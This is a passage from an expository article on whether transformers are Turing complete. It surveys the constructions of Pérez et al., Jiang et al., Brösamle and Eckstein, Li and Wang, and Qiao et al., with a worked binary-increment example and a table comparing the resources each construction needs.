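The condition on the inputs also excludes most strings of symbols. If bits are represented by the numbers 0 and 1, two different neighbours differ by 1, which exceeds $\omega(1/n)$ once $n$ is large. With $\omega(r) = 10r$, a string of more than ten bits is allowed only if all its bits are equal, so only two of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits remain. Representing the symbols by other vectors does not help, because a finite alphabet always has a smallest distance between two different vectors. In experiments by Furuya and colleagues, physical time series fit the assumption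 of gradual change at the scales they measured, but the input vectors of text did not fit it well.

Length also means something different here than it does for a Turing machine. Adding tokens records the same time interval in more detail, while a longer string on a tape contains new symbols that may take many more steps to process. The approximating network still has a fixed depth, and the input length determines how much work it does.

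## What has to be added to make a transformer Turing complete

To match a Turing machine, a transformer needs a loop and storage that can grow, neither of which a fixed encoder has. A decoder has both because it feeds each token it generates back in as input and can attend to every token it has generated so far.

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, used this loop to simulate any Turing machine step by step. They built one network for each machine, and that network works for inputs of any length.

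### A record of steps instead of a tape

In this construction, each token the decoder writes describes one step of the machine by giving its state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its previous move. A machine has finitely many such combinations, so a finite vocabulary is enough. The decoder does not store the tape, so the network works out the contents of a tape cell from these tokens when required.

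As an example, take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. Cell 0 is blank and the input starts in cell 1. The machine moves right past the last digit, then turns back in the state Carry. In that state it changes every 1 to 0 and keeps moving left until it meets a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1. It then moves right and halts. On the input 01 it takes these steps:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
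|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | blank | blank | right |
| 1 | Read | 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 2 | Read | 2 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 3 | Read | 3 | blank | blank | left |
| 4 | Carry | 2 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 5 | Carry | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 6 | Halt | 2 | 0 | | |

The tape now reads 10. The simulation uses one encoder layer and three decoder layers, with vectors of 31 numbers for this machine.

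The first decoder layer applies the machine's rules. Its feed-forward network has one hidden unit for each state-symbol pair (12 here), and the active unit determines the next state, the symbol to write and the move. While the machine is still reading its input, this layer also copies the next input symbol from the encoder. After that, the next symbol depends on what the machine has written, and the other two layers find it.

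The second layer locates the machine's head. It gives all steps so far equal attention weight and averages their moves, counting right as 1 and left as −1. The moves in steps 0 to 3 are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 1/2, so after four steps the head is on cell 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The third layer looks for the last step at which the head was on that cell. Let $c_j$ be the cell at step $j$. To predict step $i+1$, the layer uses the query and keys

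$$q = \left(\frac{c_{i+1}}{i+1},\ \frac{1}{i+1},\ \frac{1}{3(i+1)^2}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\frac{1}{j+1},\ \frac{-c_j}{j+1},\ \frac{1}{(j+1)^2}\right),$$

whose dot product is

$$\frac{1}{(i+1)(j+1)}\left[c_{i+1} - c_j + \frac{1}{3(i+1)(j+1)}\right].$$

The score is minus the absolute value of this product, so hard attention selects the step whose product is closest to zero. If step $j$ was on a different cell, the bracket is at least 2/3 in size. If it was on the same cell, only the small last term remains, and it is smaller for later steps. The products for predicting steps 4 and 6 are:

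| Earlier step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting step 4 | 0.521 | 0.130 | 0.0023 | −0.061 | | |
| Predicting step 6 | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.0010 | −0.041 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |

For step 4, the layer selects step 2, when the machine wrote 1 in cell 2. At step 6, the head is on cell 2 again. The machine has visited this cell at steps 2 and 4, and the layer selects step 4, so it retrieves the current symbol 0, not the old 1.

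The head first reached cell 3 at step 3, so no earlier step matched. When no earlier step matches, the product is closest to zero for the step just before. The machine moves at every step, so it cannot have been on the same cell one step earlier, and the network can treat this result as a sign that the cell is still blank.

### What the simulation assumes

This construction relies heavily on hard attention. At step 6, the selected score exceeds the next highest by only 0.0007, and the gap is much smaller in longer runs. If the head was on the current cell at steps 996 and 998, the two scores for predicting step 1,000 differ by about $1.3 \times 10^{-15}$. Softmax would divide its weight almost equally between the two steps unless the network multiplied the scores by more than $10^{15}$, and longer runs would need still larger factors.

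The positional encoding is also unusual because it contains the position $i$ itself, along with $1/i$ and $1/i^2$, so a computation of $T$ steps needs on the order of $\log T$ bits of precision. With a fixed number of bits, the encoding could take only finitely many values. Pérez and colleagues point out that it would then just enlarge the alphabet, and the network's output would again depend only on the proportions of the symbols.

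The number of tokens a decoder may write determines which problems it can solve. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) credits Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) with showing that the problems decoders can solve with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens are those that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Without intermediate tokens, a fixed transformer with similar precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

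In *On the Computational Power of Transformers and Its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020) examined which parts of the architecture are necessary for Turing completeness. They used a transformer to simulate a recurrent network, which can store a whole tape in the digits of a few numbers. This makes the proof simpler but requires more precision than keeping a record of steps. They found that positional encodings are unnecessary if the attention is masked, because the mask already gives some information about order.

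However, the skip connection around the decoder's attention to the encoder is necessary. Without it, that attention outputs only an average of vectors computed from the input. For a one-token input there is only one vector to average, so the decoder would produce the same output at every step, whatever it had written before.

Full attention is not necessary either. Zaheer and colleagues proved that a transformer with BigBird's sparse attention in both the encoder and the decoder is Turing complete. They reused most of Pérez and colleagues' proof, but a token in a sparse decoder cannot attend to the entire history to find the last visit to a tape cell, so they replaced that lookup with one that works through sparse connections.

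### Replacing lookup with counting

Jiang and colleagues avoid the lookup by simulating a counter machine instead, which has finitely many states and a few counters that hold whole numbers. The machine can add to a counter, subtract from it and test whether it is zero. Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation, although they may take exponentially longer than a Turing machine.

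Softmax attention is well suited to counting because a head with equal weights computes averages exactly. Each generated token records the rule that the counter machine has just applied. A counter's current value is its starting value plus the changes made by all the rules in the chain, regardless of token order.

This makes PARITY easy. To check whether *aabaa* has an even number of *a*'s, the machine starts with the count 4 and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. The head gives every *a* the value 1, every "subtract" token the value −2 and everything else 0. The average is 4/5 at first, 1/3 after one subtraction and 0 after two. The network writes the accepting token when the average is 0. With three *a*'s, the count would go from 1 to −1, and the network would reject.

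The construction is unusual in multiplying attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the sequence length, as Chiang and Cholak suggested, and in using some hidden units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. It needs these units because a positive counter may produce an average as small as $1/n$, and a ReLU network with fixed weights cannot turn arbitrarily small positive numbers into full-size signals.

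Without positional encodings, this method works if the order of the input symbols does not matter or if the input consists of blocks, such as some *a*'s followed by some *b*'s. It cannot recognize palindromes. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for inputs of up to $n$ symbols, a finite automaton whose size is polynomial in $n$ can replace the network's chain of thought. To check a palindrome of 40 bits, an automaton has to distinguish all $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible first halves.

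For general inputs, the construction adds a relative positional encoding that is the same for every machine. It uses the binary digits after the first zero in the current position as a pattern that marks some of the earlier tokens. For the input *aba*, the pattern 101 marks the *a*'s. The network writes filler tokens until the length is 21 (10101 in binary), which gives this pattern. It then records this length with a special token and continues to length 50 (110010 in binary), whose pattern 010 marks the *b*. These two lengths encode the whole input as numbers, which the counter machine can process.

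The theorem establishes what softmax can compute in principle, but the encoding is too inefficient to be practical. An input of 40 symbols requires more than two trillion filler tokens before the computation starts.

Jiang and colleagues also show that an idealised learning procedure that favours simple networks would find a solution that works at all lengths. They trained small decoders on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising primes, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. When numbers were written as repeated letters, accuracy was at least 99.7% on inputs up to three times as long. When numbers were written in binary, accuracy was 100% with the special encoding, but without it accuracy was 64% to 95% at the trained lengths and at most 0.4% on longer inputs. The results agree with the theory, but a counter machine had laid out the chains of steps in advance.

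### Lower precision in a slightly larger network

In practice, models often store numbers with 16 bits or fewer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) therefore keeps the precision very low and lets the network grow instead. It constructs a softmax decoder for all computations of up to $\hat t$ steps, with depth and width of order $\log \hat t$ and precision that grows only like $\log\log \hat t$. The number of generated tokens is proportional to the sum of the running time and the input length.

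They write each position in binary across many coordinates, so that almost every internal value is −1, 0 or 1. This keeps attention scores well apart. For example, with 20-bit positions written in −1 and 1, the dot product of two equal codes is 20 and that of two different codes is at most 18. This minimum gap of 2 is the same for position 10 as for position 1,000,000, whereas the gaps in Pérez and colleagues' construction shrink as the run gets longer. Moderate weights are therefore enough to bring softmax close to hard attention.

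The network depends only weakly on the time bound. Raising the bound from a million steps to a trillion doubles its logarithm, which roughly doubles the network's depth and width and multiplies the number of parameters by eight. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that rounding to bfloat16 is accurate enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

A variant lets the model write a summary of its work, discard everything else and continue from the summary. Its context then only has to be as long as the tape, and the size of the network depends on how much tape the machine uses, not how long it runs. A machine that runs for a trillion steps on 1,000 cells needs a context of order 1,000 instead of a trillion.

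Brösamle and Eckstein tested both versions by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the context became too long. Making these models larger helped, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect. This fits better with a theory in which longer computations need larger networks than with one in which they need more precision. The evidence comes from a single task, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers often have trouble learning even functions that their theorems cover, such as the behaviour of finite automata.

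### Constant precision with a longer window

*Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the weights and precision fixed and instead lengthens the context window, the stretch of recent tokens that the decoder can attend to.

One construction simulates a machine that stores its data in a queue. At each step, the machine removes a symbol from the front and may add symbols at the back. A decoder with a sliding window works similarly, since each new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. An attention head only has to read the oldest token, which hard attention can do without averaging over the rest.

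A queue can simulate a tape, but moving the tape head one cell may require cycling through the whole queue. Each step of a machine that uses $s$ cells can then take on the order of $s$ tokens. In a 2026 paper, Li and Wang reduced this to order $s^c$, where $c$ can be any fixed positive number if the network has enough heads and layers.

They also proved that a window of length $s$ gives these fixed networks exactly the power of Turing machines that use on the order of $s$ tape cells. If the window's length is fixed, such a decoder has only finitely many possible states, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

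### Limits for a single fixed decoder

These positive results seem to conflict with *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that no standard decoder with fixed weights and finite precision is Turing complete, even with any amount of chain of thought. The proof covers decoders with softmax attention, rotary position embeddings and a causal mask.

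A transformer with finite precision cannot correctly add up arbitrarily many ones. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different values, so a correct calculator must distinguish every number of repetitions. But with finite precision, the rotation angles eventually repeat, and the total of the exponentials in softmax exceeds the largest number that the format can hold. Beyond some length, adding a suitable number of further repetitions leaves the final vector unchanged, so the decoder writes the same next token for both inputs. Both sequences then end in the same way, so the argument applies again to each later token, and a longer chain of thought never separates them.

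With six decimal places, the proof requires more than $10^{12}$ repetitions, so it does not explain errors on sums of ordinary length.

Infinite precision removes this obstacle, but softmax still dilutes the influence of each token. As in Hahn's argument for encoders, bounded attention scores limit the weight on any one token, here to the order of $1/j$ at position $j$, which attends to $j$ tokens. After one layer, changing a single early token therefore changes the vector at a later position $j$ by at most this order. In the second layer, position $n$ also receives the changes at all positions before it, which add up to roughly

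$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx \frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

Each further layer can contribute another factor of $\ln n$. For a decoder with $L$ layers, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token before the last position changes the output scores by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on the input. Hahn's bound for encoders has no logarithms because every position there averages over all $n$ tokens. In a decoder, early positions average over only a few tokens, so they pass on larger changes.

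The rate is the best possible. In a network that always averages equally, changing the first of 1,000 tokens by 1 changes the last vector by 0.001 after one layer and 0.0095 after two.

This matters for tasks in which a single symbol can change the answer. In a long expression full of zeros, replacing the final "+1" with "∗1" changes the result from 1 to 0. When the decoder first has to write different tokens for the two expressions, its contexts differ only in that symbol. Its output scores are then almost the same for both expressions, so it cannot choose the right token by a fixed margin at every length. A longer chain of thought lengthens the context, which tightens the bound.

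For deep networks, the bound gives little information at realistic context lengths. With 12 layers, $(\ln n)^{11}/n$ stays above 1 until $n$ reaches about $5 \times 10^{17}$ tokens, even before we multiply by $C$.

The result also leaves open whether a decoder could be correct by ever smaller margins, which is enough if it always picks the highest-scoring token. Qiao and colleagues show that randomly trained weights have probability zero of achieving this if the distribution of the weights does not concentrate on any set of volume zero and the number of permitted chains of thought grows more slowly than roughly $\sqrt n$. Many tasks permit far more chains of thought than that. It remains an open problem whether the infinite-precision decoder is Turing complete without such conditions.

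### Memory outside the transformer

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent, a system that calls a transformer repeatedly and stores text in an external memory, is Turing complete even with finite precision. The memory contains the Turing machine's tape, with a marker for the machine's state just before the symbol under its head. One transformer checks whether the machine has halted. If it has not, a simple search tool passes the symbols around the marker to a second transformer, which applies one rule. Another tool then writes the result back to memory.

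In the binary addition above, the memory before step 4 is `0 [Carry] 1` between two blanks. The second transformer receives these symbols and returns `[Carry] 0 0`, because the machine replaces the 1 with 0 and moves left. It next receives `blank [Carry] 0` and returns `blank 1 [Halt]`. The memory then contains `1 [Halt] 0`, which is the correct result, 10, with the marker between its digits.

The transformer that applies the rules always receives a short input, so the tape's length does not matter. It looks up an entry in a finite table, as the first layer of Pérez and colleagues' decoder does. The agent gets its unlimited power from the loop, the memory and the tools. One transformer can play both roles if a symbol in the prompt indicates which one to play.

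Qiao and colleagues used 1,300 arithmetic expressions to compare language models answering in a single response with agents that calculated one operation at a time. For expressions with 30 operators, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher across three models. On short expressions, the agents were sometimes worse, since each extra call can introduce an error. Thirty operators are far too few for the theorems about unbounded length to matter, so the gap is better explained by ordinary mistakes in long calculations.

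### What may grow

The constructions differ mainly in which resource can grow. The table compares them for a machine that takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ tape cells, ignoring constant factors. The figures for softmax decoders come from Brösamle and Eckstein.

| Construction | Attention | Same network for all inputs? | Bits per number | Tokens written | Context or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Yes | $\log t$ | $t$ | $t$ |
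| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, scores times $\log n$ | Yes | $t$ | exponential in $t$ | exponential in $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | No, depth and width grow like $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $t$ | $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Softmax | No, depth and width grow like $\log s$ | $\log\log s$ | $t$ | $s$ |
| Li and Wang (2025) | Hard | Yes | constant | $s\,t$ | window of $s$ |
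| Agent of Qiao and colleagues | Softmax | Yes | constant | $t$ | outside memory of up to $t$, plus the input |

None of the positive results contradicts the limits for a single decoder. The finite-precision theorem concerns a decoder that applies softmax to everything written so far. Li and Wang also use constant precision, but their decoder reads one token at the end of a window whose length depends on the task. The bound on a token's influence does not apply to Jiang and colleagues' network, because its scores grow like $\log n$ and its threshold units can magnify tiny differences without limit. That bound tends to zero only for a fixed number of layers $L$, and in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction the number of layers grows with the length of the computation.

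The two 2026 papers also disagree about whether Jiang and colleagues' result covers all lengths with one network. Qiao and colleagues list it among constructions that need a new transformer for each maximum length, while Brösamle and Eckstein call it the only "truly uniform" softmax construction they are aware of. The definitions in Jiang and colleagues' paper support Brösamle and Eckstein, because the network has no absolute positions or fixed context window and the same weights apply to arbitrarily long inputs. The factor $\log n$ changes with length, but it follows a fixed formula and adds no parameters. Qiao and colleagues' list also includes Pérez and colleagues' construction, which also uses one network for all input lengths.
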